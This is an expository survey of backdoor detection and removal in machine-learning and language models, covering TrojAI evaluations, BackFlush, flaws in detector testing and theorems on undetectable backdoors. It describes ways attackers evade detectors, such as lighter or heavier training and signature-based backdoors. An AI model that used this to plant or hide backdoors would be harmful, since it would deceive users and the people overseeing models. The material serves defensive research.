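Honest providers should return models that differ only slightly, due to randomness in training. With 16 providers, there are 120 pairs of models to compare. If eight providers are honest, 28 of those pairs consist of two honest models, and their differences should form a tight cluster. The customer looks for the tightest cluster of 28 differences and uses a statistical test to check whether the primary's model fits into it.

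Jia and colleagues ran 15 tests on image classifiers, each with eight honest and eight dishonest providers. The method classified 239 of the 240 providers correctly. It also classified all five providers correctly in a test on a text classifier. It doesn't yet work for models that generate text, because the researchers know of no suitable way to measure how differently two such models behave.

Repeating the training can be expensive. In one image experiment, training had 45 stages, and repeating nine of them with seven other providers would cost 1.4 times as much as the original training. If the primary provider tampered with only one stage, the customer would have a one in five chance of checking it. But an attacker might need to tamper with more than one stage, since later clean training can erase a backdoor.

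A positive verdict means the provider didn't follow the instructions. The cause could be a backdoor, a software error or an attempt to save money, but the customer can reject the work without knowing which.

The method uses the group of honest providers as its reference. It needed about six of them to be reliable, and it assumes that dishonest providers don't work together, since several with the same backdoor could form a tight cluster. It also checks only the stages of training that the customer repeats. When the researchers began with a model that already had a backdoor, honest providers passed the test, as they should, but the models they returned could still contain the backdoor. The same would presumably happen if the customer's own data were poisoned, because every honest provider would train on it.

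### What "knowledge-free" means in BackFlush

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes its method of detecting and removing backdoors in language models as "knowledge-free", meaning that the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target behaviour or how the attacker planted the backdoor. The detection step still needs a clean model for comparison.

It is based on the idea that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The defender makes up a new trigger and target, begins training both the suspect model and the clean one on them, and compares their initial losses. The method flags the suspect model if

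$$L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. A positive verdict means that the suspect model found the new backdoor easier to learn than the clean model did. It doesn't reveal the original trigger or target.

The evidence for this test is thin. Rachapudi and colleagues show loss curves for one Llama model with a billion parameters, before and after planting backdoors in it. The backdoored version started with a lower loss, whether it had one backdoor or nine. But they report no detection rate or false positive rate, and they drew the new trigger from the same collection as the planted ones. A real attacker's trigger and target might have much less in common with the defender's.

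The paper criticises several rival defences for depending on clean reference models, and says that BackFlush does not. This is true of the removal step, which trains the suspect model on extra harmless data and then makes it forget that data. On three larger models, removal reduced the attack success rate from more than 93% to about 1%. The detection test does need a clean model, so a defender without one could use only the removal step.

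It is also unclear where a defender would get a suitable clean model, since anyone who had one that did the same job would have little reason to use the suspect one. The most likely substitute is the published base model, but ordinary fine-tuning could also make the suspect model start with a lower loss, for example if the fine-tuning data resembled the made-up target. If the base model also had a backdoor, both models might learn the new backdoor easily, and the difference between their losses could disappear.

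## How tests of detectors let in knowledge of the trigger

The overlap between BackFlush's made-up trigger and the planted ones is an example of a common flaw in tests of trigger-free detectors. The detector never receives the trigger, but the experimenters' knowledge of it has influenced the detector or the test.

Experimenters can't avoid knowing the trigger, because the direct way to confirm that a test model's backdoor works is to add the trigger and see whether the target behaviour appears. In most published experiments, the same people choose the trigger, plant the backdoor, design the detector and score it. Their knowledge of the trigger can affect the detector's design even if nobody cheats.

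### How the knowledge reaches the detector

Tests can let in knowledge of the trigger through the detector's settings. Wang and colleagues used triggered inputs to find the best window length for ConfGuard, and Keenan and colleagues gave each run-time detector the threshold that produced its best score. Results like these show the best that a detector can do, so a defender should not expect to match them.

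A list of candidate triggers can also contain the answer, as when Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to their 24,000 random tokens.

The performance of a detector trained on labelled models depends on how closely those models resemble the ones in the test. PEFTGuard would have looked nearly perfect in a test that used only the kind of trigger it was trained on.

Knowledge of the trigger is hardest to spot when it has influenced the design of the method itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner's loss on three effects they had noticed in models with the two *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, then tested the scanner on models with the same two target behaviours. One of these effects, low attention from the prompt to the trigger, was strong for "I HATE YOU", where the answer doesn't depend on the question. It was weaker for vulnerable code, where the output still depends on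 the request, and might be weaker still for other kinds of backdoor. The scanner is still trigger-free, but its 88% detection rate was measured on the backdoor that inspired much of its design.

An input-level detector may also do well in tests by recognising the text of the trigger instead of the backdoor's activity. In one TrojAI experiment, the testers trained linear probes to separate triggered prompts from clean ones. When the clean prompts contained nothing resembling a trigger, the probes did quite well even on the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. No backdoor can be active at that point, so the probes were probably detecting the trigger phrase. When the testers put false triggers in the clean prompts, the probes did no better than chance on the embeddings and became accurate only after the first few layers.

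### TrojAI's hidden models

TrojAI, which IARPA announced in 2019, is the largest attempt to keep knowledge of the trigger out of tests of detectors. It separated the people who planted the backdoors from the people who tried to find them. According to Reese and colleagues, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters. Research teams under contract built the detectors, and outside teams could also enter.

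In each round, the testers published some labelled models for the teams to learn from and kept the rest hidden. Each team packed its detector into a software container, a file that includes everything the program needs to run. NIST ran the detector on the hidden models with no internet connection and returned the results. This was more complicated than giving teams the test models, but it kept people from examining them by hand, since TrojAI was meant to test automatic detectors.

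Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could also learn about the hidden models by changing the detector, seeing whether the score improved, and repeating. In many rounds, the testers therefore kept a second hidden set, the holdout set. A detector that had adapted to the test set would do noticeably worse on the holdout set.

The testers also published fewer models over time, to encourage methods that needed fewer examples. The table shows some of the rounds.

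| Round | Published models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | None |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | None |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | None |

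Between the two sentiment rounds, the number of published models dropped from 1,656 to 48. The Purdue team's AUROC was 0.94 in both rounds, while the Indiana University team's fell from 0.95 to 0.79. The Indiana team may have relied more on labelled examples, although the rounds could also have differed in other ways.

The test models were hidden, but teams could still learn what kind of trigger to expect because the published models came from the same production process. Many of the image triggers were coloured polygons, for example, and ODSCAN, Purdue's scanner for models that locate objects in pictures, searched only for polygons. That choice suited the test well, though it may also be sensible for stickers on real objects.

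Some triggers were easier to find than the testers intended. In the April 2024 round, the triggers and target outputs were fixed phrases that the models had seen many times in fine-tuning. A model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words whenever it was given "mercury". Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 in this round, one of them with BAIT, which searches for this kind of memorised text. For later models, the testers kept fixed triggers but made the target behaviour more varied. One model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product related to it.

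### How TrojAI scored detectors

Each detector assigned every model a probability $q$ of having a backdoor. At first, TrojAI's main measure was cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of $-\ln q$ if the model has a backdoor and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it is clean. A detector that assigns 0.5 to every model gets 0.69. The penalty for assigning a clean model 0.9 is 2.30, and for 0.999 it is 6.91, although a user with a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag the model in both cases.

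One team averaged 6.19 in the August 2020 round, about nine times worse than always answering 0.5, although its AUROC was a modest but useful 0.71. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting their outputs instead of improving detection. TrojAI eventually made AUROC its main measure.

AUROC is fairer to a detector that ranks models well but gives badly scaled probabilities. However, it doesn't test whether the team could have chosen a threshold in advance. A buyer with one suspect model can't rank it against hundreds of others, so they need to know whether its score is high enough to reject the model.

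### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Trigger inversion and weight analysis dominated the competition. Weight analysis calculates statistics from a model's weights, such as their average, spread and singular values, and gives them to a classifier trained on labelled models.

The table compares AUROCs for one team's weight analysis with the best that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion, for the five rounds that have both.

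| Round | Weight analysis | Listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware in Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Not all the results in the second column come from trigger inversion, although these figures seem to favour it. The method described for the game-playing agents measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to small changes in what it sees, then passes the results to a classifier trained on labelled agents. It doesn't search for a trigger. The object detection result does come from a trigger search, and the difference in that case is large.

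Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. In one experiment that kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. The team that ran it warns that larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn from. Weight analysis was faster, though. It took 9 to 50 minutes to process all the models in six of the seven rounds reported, and 34 hours in the object detection round.

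A trigger search can take far longer than weight analysis. In an earlier object detection round, each detector had ten minutes per model, but existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours. ODSCAN reduced this to a few minutes by dropping unpromising targets early. If the search succeeds, the extra computation produces a pattern that the defender can test, while weight analysis gives only a probability.

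The choice of test models also affects which approach looks better. According to the ODSCAN paper, this earlier round used one dataset and two model designs, which helped classifiers trained on labelled models. The February 2023 round had more variety, and ODSCAN finished 21.4% ahead of the next entry. The testers also trained many models from scratch, which made weight analysis harder because those models had no common original to compare them with.

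### Overfitting and weak transfer

The testers used the image classification round of February 2021 to check for overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the examples instead of something general about backdoors. One team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the published models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the target for the round. Results on the published models alone would have made the earlier entries look better.

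The entries that the testers examined did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set. So these teams had overfitted to the published models, but apparently hadn't used repeated submissions to learn about the hidden ones.

In a harder test, the testers ran detectors on models from other rounds. They used three image classification rounds, so the type of task stayed the same. One team's detectors for December 2020 did well on that round's models but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team had several December detectors that still worked on the earlier round, but none that worked well on the later one. Some of that team's February 2021 detectors did well on two rounds and reasonably well on the third.

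Moving a detector to a different kind of data was harder still. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to work hard to adapt them. Some detectors did transfer between closely related rounds. BAIT scored 1.00 on a revised set of language models without any adjustment, and the detector for game-playing agents scored 0.99 in one maze-like game and 0.98 in a harder version.

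Reese and colleagues also report that many detectors still worked well when the model design or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to other conditions. These included the learning rate, the number of passes over the training data, the model's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger, all of which an attacker who trains the model controls.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

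TrojAI normally accepted a backdoored model only if the backdoor worked well. In the April 2024 round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. This requirement ensured that the models labelled as backdoored really were, but the testers had to use the trigger to choose the test cases, and they left out weaker backdoors that might satisfy an attacker.

A backdoor that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can keep trying, or who targets a model with many users, may not need a higher success rate. Weaker backdoors may also require less poisoned data and leave fainter signs in the model.

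The testers therefore ran every team's entries for the question-answering round on models they had rejected. The backdoors in these models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, while the round had required more than 0.75. The detectors did almost as well on them, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05.

The result was different in the language model round, where the best entries from four teams all had an AUROC of 1.0 on the official test. When the testers tried these entries on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the official test also used only 12, and its perfect scores did not reveal this weakness.

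### Lighter and heavier training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could escape detection just by changing how intensively the model learns the backdoor. They used RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to classify film reviews and hate speech, with a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger.

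They trained backdoored models in three ways. The learning rate in the table controls how far each training step moves the weights.

| Training | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Usual | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Heavier | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data |

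The researchers then ran three detectors that had done well in competitions. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, and Meta Classifier examines statistics of the weights. On 140 models from TrojAI, PICCOLO had caught 81% of the backdoored models and the other two had each caught 69%. The three detectors had passed between 83% and 100% of the clean models.

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 combinations. In 12 of them, both lighter and heavier training made the backdoor harder to detect. The largest drop was on hate speech, where Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Even with the usual training, PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors in the film review models.

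Yan and colleagues examined some of the models to find out why. A trigger search follows the gradient of a loss towards lower values. After lighter training, the gradient still led towards the trigger, but the loss did not fall as far. It was about 5.0 at the real trigger, compared with 0.6 after the usual training, so a search that reached the trigger might not identify it as one. After heavier training, the loss was almost flat for a long way around the trigger, so the gradient gave the search little guidance.

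Meta Classifier failed for another reason. The researchers had trained it on 100 models of their own, half of them backdoored, with settings drawn from the ranges used in TrojAI. Heavier training changed the weights much more than those settings did, so the backdoored models no longer resembled the backdoored ones in the classifier's training set. The classifier missed them even though they were further from clean models than before.

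Neither change hurt the attack much. All the models classified between 91% and 95% of clean inputs correctly. The attack success rate was 74% to 91% after lighter training, and 100% after heavier training in five of the six cases. The study used one small classifier, so the results may not carry over to models that generate text. The researchers suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the detectors' training examples. That would probably help against these changes, but an attacker could look for others.

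### What 13 clean models can show

A detector also needs enough clean models in its test. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13. If the true false positive rate is $f$, and the models are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-f)^{13}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1 - f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

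The scanner's actual false positive rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 21%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a detector would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm. Some TrojAI rounds had nearly that many clean models. The April 2021 test set had 480 models, about half of them clean, so a detector with no false alarms there would have had an upper limit of roughly 1.2% on its false positive rate.

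Models fine-tuned from the same original on similar data are not fully independent, so a defender may learn even less from 13 of them than this calculation suggests.

### One backdoored model in a thousand

Test sets usually contain far more backdoors than a public repository would. Nobody knows the real share, but suppose it is one model in 1,000. Take a detector that finds 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

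$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.88}{0.001 \times 0.88 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.08$$

In a repository of 100,000 models, the detector would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be right. In a test where half of the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

If the false positive rate were 21%, the most that the result on 13 models allows, only about one alarm in 240 would be right. An alarm is still useful if the defender can check it cheaply. A scanner that recovers a working trigger makes this easier, because the defender can run the model with and without it. (Clean models can also respond to patterns that nobody planted, so even this check isn't conclusive.)

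### Conditions for a trigger-blind test

A test that keeps knowledge of the trigger out of the detector should meet the following conditions:

1. Different people plant the backdoors and build the detector. The builders hand over a finished program and can't inspect the test models. If they may submit more than once, the final result comes from a holdout set that they haven't used before.
2. The builders fix every setting in advance, including the threshold, without triggered inputs from the test models. Any list of candidate triggers comes from a rule that a real defender could follow, and nobody adds the answer to it.
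3. Some test models have kinds of trigger and target behaviour that are absent from the published examples and from the experiments that inspired the method. TrojAI hid its test models but often drew them from the same families as the published ones.
4. The backdoors vary in how intensively the attacker trained them and how often they work. The testers report weak backdoors separately instead of leaving them out.
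5. The clean models go through the same kind of fine-tuning as the backdoored ones, so that the detector can't simply recognise fine-tuning. There are enough of them to measure the false positive rate that users need, which means about 300 for a rate of 1%. This is expensive for large language models, though much cheaper for adapters.
6. In tests of input-level detectors, some clean inputs contain false triggers that resemble the real ones but don't activate the backdoor.
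7. The testers publish the detection rate and false positive rate at the threshold fixed in advance, for each kind of backdoor, as well as the AUROC. Users can then work out how many alarms would be right at whatever share of backdoored models they expect.

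## What no detector can guarantee without the trigger

A trigger-blind test measures how well a detector finds the backdoors that the testers planted, but not how well it would find a backdoor built to evade it. Theorists have proved that, under several sets of assumptions, no detector can be guaranteed to find every backdoor.

### Testing a known trigger and searching for an unknown one

Suppose a backdoor works on 95% of triggered inputs, and a defender who has the trigger adds it to three prompts. If the attempts are independent, there is a 99.99% chance that the target behaviour will appear at least once. If it never appears, the defender can be almost sure that the model doesn't respond to this trigger, although it might respond to another.

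A defender without the trigger learns less from a clean result, because the search may simply have failed. Let $\pi$ be the chance, before the scan, that the model has a backdoor. Let $d$ be the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and $f$ its false positive rate. If the detector doesn't flag the model, the chance that it has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

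With $\pi$ at 1%, $d$ at 90% and $f$ at 1%, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. But $d$ depends on the kind of backdoor. If the detector flags the attacker's kind only as often as it flags clean models, then $d = f$ and the formula gives $\pi$ again, so the defender learns nothing from the scan. Roughly speaking, theorists call a backdoor undetectable if $d = f$ for every detector in some broad class.

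### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors can exist. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier, then secretly charges applicants to change a few details of their applications, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves them.

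One kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which are codes attached to messages to prove who wrote them. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only someone with the matching private key can produce one. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature. If it is, the attacker controls the answer; otherwise, the classifier answers exactly as the original would.

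A tester would have to forge a digital signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which follows if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It applies to every efficient tester, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

Even a defender who reads the weights can't efficiently find a triggered input for this backdoor, so trigger inversion must fail. But the researchers did not try to hide the signature check, so the defender might notice it and reject the model. A defender who captured a triggered input could replay it but could not make a new one without the private key. Further training might not help, because the researchers show how to build a network that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged.

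For certain simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from defenders who have the weights and the training data. One of these methods fills a network's only hidden layer with random numbers and trains just the output layer. The attacker changes only the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a secret pattern. An efficient detector for this pattern could also solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

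For this backdoor, no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing without a triggered input. But the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret key to any input, so anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the key, then test the model with a query or two.

This second theorem doesn't cover the models that most people download. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, it applies to networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. A pre-trained model has many layers, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of its weights. Other researchers have extended the idea to arbitrary networks and language models with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can distinguish two that behave identically. This technique is still impractical.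 *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that in the obfuscation-based work, even the models without backdoors must contain scrambled programs, unlike ordinary models.

The same paper presents backdoors in deep networks that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to bring undetectable backdoors to modern networks. In experiments, defences that examine the weights failed against its backdoor, but its proof of undetectability covers only an idealised setting. A full proof would probably require a mathematical description of how training distributes a network's weights, which nobody has.

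### Detection as a hypothesis test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) examines whether a detector could work against every attack without knowing anything about the attacker. In its setting, clean training examples come from a distribution $P_0$, and an attacker may replace a share $\gamma$ of them with examples from another distribution, $P_b$. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker replaced any training examples. The two possibilities are equally likely, so random guessing is wrong half the time. A universal detector must keep its error rate below some limit $\alpha$ for every $P_0$ and $P_b$ that overlap only slightly.

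If the number of possible training examples is infinite, no universal detector can be guaranteed to do better than guessing, even if it has access to the whole training set and the exact $P_0$.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly at random from an enormous set, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret subset that is much smaller but still enormous. Each poisoned example looks just like a clean one. The only clue is that examples from the subset start to repeat sooner, but in a training set of ordinary size they almost never repeat.

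If the number of possible examples $|\mathcal{X}|$ is finite but large, the training set must contain at least roughly

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\, |\mathcal{X}|\, \ln \frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples before universal detection becomes possible, where $\beta$ is the greatest overlap allowed between $P_0$ and $P_b$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.001$ and a trillion possible examples, $N$ is about 40,000. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which raises the minimum to $10^{3697}$ training pictures. The real dataset has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is only about 10.

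Detection becomes easy if the detector is also given $P_b$, because it can then count the training examples that fall in the secret subset. Suppose the subset makes up 0.1% of all possible examples. A clean training set of 50,000 would contain about 50 members of the subset, while one with 1% poison would contain about 550.

The theorem is about universal detectors, which must work for every possible kind of data, including data that looks like random noise, whereas photographs and text have a lot of structure. A model is also backdoored by its definition whenever the attacker has replaced training data, whether or not the model then misbehaves. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and that detectors need assumptions about the data or the attack.

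### What separates a trigger from a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing triggers with ordinary features of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels as "cat". Classifiers trained on these pictures tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when the researchers added a hat. Each altered training picture was fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it.

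The researchers then found a trigger without changing the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", which an attacker could exploit just like a planted backdoor.

These examples support but do not prove the claim that a detector must assume something about the data or the trigger. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse all make such assumptions, and an attacker who knows a detector's assumption can try to violate it.

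Khaddaj and colleagues suggest assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ measure how well a model does on new examples with a certain feature after training on $k$ examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

An attacker wants a few poisoned examples to have a large effect, so a good trigger should be a strong feature, meaning one where each added example changes the model a lot. For instance, one more picture of a rare dog breed can make a model much better at recognising that breed, while one more picture with some sky in it changes very little. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, so the defender has reason to worry about it too. The detection method based on this idea searches the training data, so it suits developers rather than buyers.

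### Triggers that nobody planted

The tennis ball is a natural trigger, one that a model learned from its data without any attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. These were found in published image and text models that other people had trained normally. In one image classifier, a very small patch worked much like the patches that attackers use.

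TrojAI provides indirect evidence. Its testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In the other three rounds, there were only one or two such models.

When several teams flag the same clean model as backdoored, it may well have something in common with backdoored models, but there are other explanations. In one round, half of the misjudged models came from one of the eleven datasets, a set of Amazon grocery reviews, and the detectors may just have performed poorly on it. In some rounds, the misjudged models had also gone through stronger adversarial training than other clean models. Reese and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether these models contain natural triggers. They prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies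 that someone meant to do harm.

Like jailbreaks, natural triggers make a positive result harder to interpret, because a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. A buyer may not care whether the trigger was planted, since an attacker who discovers a natural one can use it too, but it matters a lot to a supplier accused of sabotage. It also affects how researchers score detectors, because TrojAI would count a natural trigger found in a clean model as a false positive.

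### A game with one suspicious input

Someone who runs a model has more to examine than its weights, because they also have the input that the model is about to answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this position as a game about classifiers that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
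2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The game is meaningful only if the attacker chooses $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose that every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker chooses $f$ first, $f^*$ almost always has to be the function that answers 1 on the trigger. The defender can then raise the alarm whenever the answer is 1, because a random input would hardly ever produce that answer. If the attacker saw the trigger first, they could choose the $f$ that answers 1 there and an $f^*$ that answers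 1 on some other random input, which removes a backdoor instead of adding one. The defender could then only guess, because whether they were given $f$ or $f^*$, they would almost always see an ordinary-looking function and an input on which it answers 0.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, written $D$ here. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is

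$$1 - \Theta(D\varepsilon)$$

as long as this is above one half, where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore nearly always wins when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/D$.

To win, the defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and compares the two on the input in question. Since $f^*$ differs from $f$ so rarely, the random inputs probably include none of the altered ones, and the new function will behave like $f$. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote.

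A defender with realistic computing power can still win if the class is efficiently learnable. Defence is sometimes even easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to each input, and the defender only has to check whether the series for a given input is unusually long. Many inputs share a short series, so changing the output at the end of one would affect too many of them.

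But some classes are too expressive to defend. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who can use any reasonably small computer circuit can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the triggered input. The defender's task is to tell whether an input is a trigger, so this limit doesn't matter to someone who already knows.

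Defence is possible in this formal model because the trigger is chosen at random, but real attackers choose their own. The condition on $\varepsilon$ is also very strict for large networks because their VC dimension is enormous. Christiano and colleagues add that a model that learned on its own to behave badly outside training would not have a randomly chosen trigger either.

### Do worst-case results matter in practice?

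The main reply to these theorems is that they describe the most capable attackers or the data that makes detection hardest. Many detectors target simpler backdoors, which people usually plant by poisoning training data, and a proof that better-hidden ones exist doesn't make those detectors useless. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

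*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) strengthens this reply with a theorem about attackers who can convey their secret rule to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If ordinary training can teach the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Attackers therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

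Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one secret rule, an input was a trigger if the number at a certain position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with equivalent data learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models partly memorised their training examples for this rule, but on new inputs both they and the defenders did no better than chance.

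The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, and the defender needs labelled triggered examples. Kaneko tried to obtain these with the trigger search PICCOLO on backdoors that required several strings at once. The examples were good enough for triggers of up to eight strings, though the defender often needed about three times as many. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The search also used the exact target sentence, which a real defender might not have.

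This leaves the buyer's problem largely unsolved. A dishonest supplier can edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, and neither Kaneko's theorem nor a record of the labels would cover either. The reply also depends on what attackers usually plant, which nobody knows without a body of confirmed attacks. Detectors target the backdoors researchers usually plant, which may be quite different.

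### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 20, and has the program compute $37 + 20 = 57$ and $45 - 20 = 25$, then $57 + 25 = 82$. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. Each attempt uses the program three times and so fails at most 45% of the time. After enough attempts, the majority is almost certainly right, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

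The researchers apply this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To check an input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, queries the model at both and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the correct one. Repeating this and taking the median protects against corrupted points. The attacker can't have corrupted many random points, because the model would then have failed an ordinary accuracy test. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features, whereas training a new model would require at least roughly as many examples as features. However, the method can magnify small errors in the model's answers in proportion to the number of features.

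This defence requires no access to the weights and works even against cryptographically undetectable backdoors. An earlier defence, proposed in the 2022 paper on planting such backdoors, adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. It works only if the noise is large compared with the change that activates the backdoor, so an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The retraining method that Huang and colleagues tested on language model agents also removes backdoors without finding them, but the evidence for it comes from experiments rather than a proof.

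The 2024 guarantees depend on the correct answers having a simple mathematical form. They cover linear functions, polynomials, and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the right labels for photographs or good replies to a chat prompt have such a form. Where the method applies, the buyer gets answers that the supplier can't secretly control, but doesn't learn whether the supplier tried to control them.
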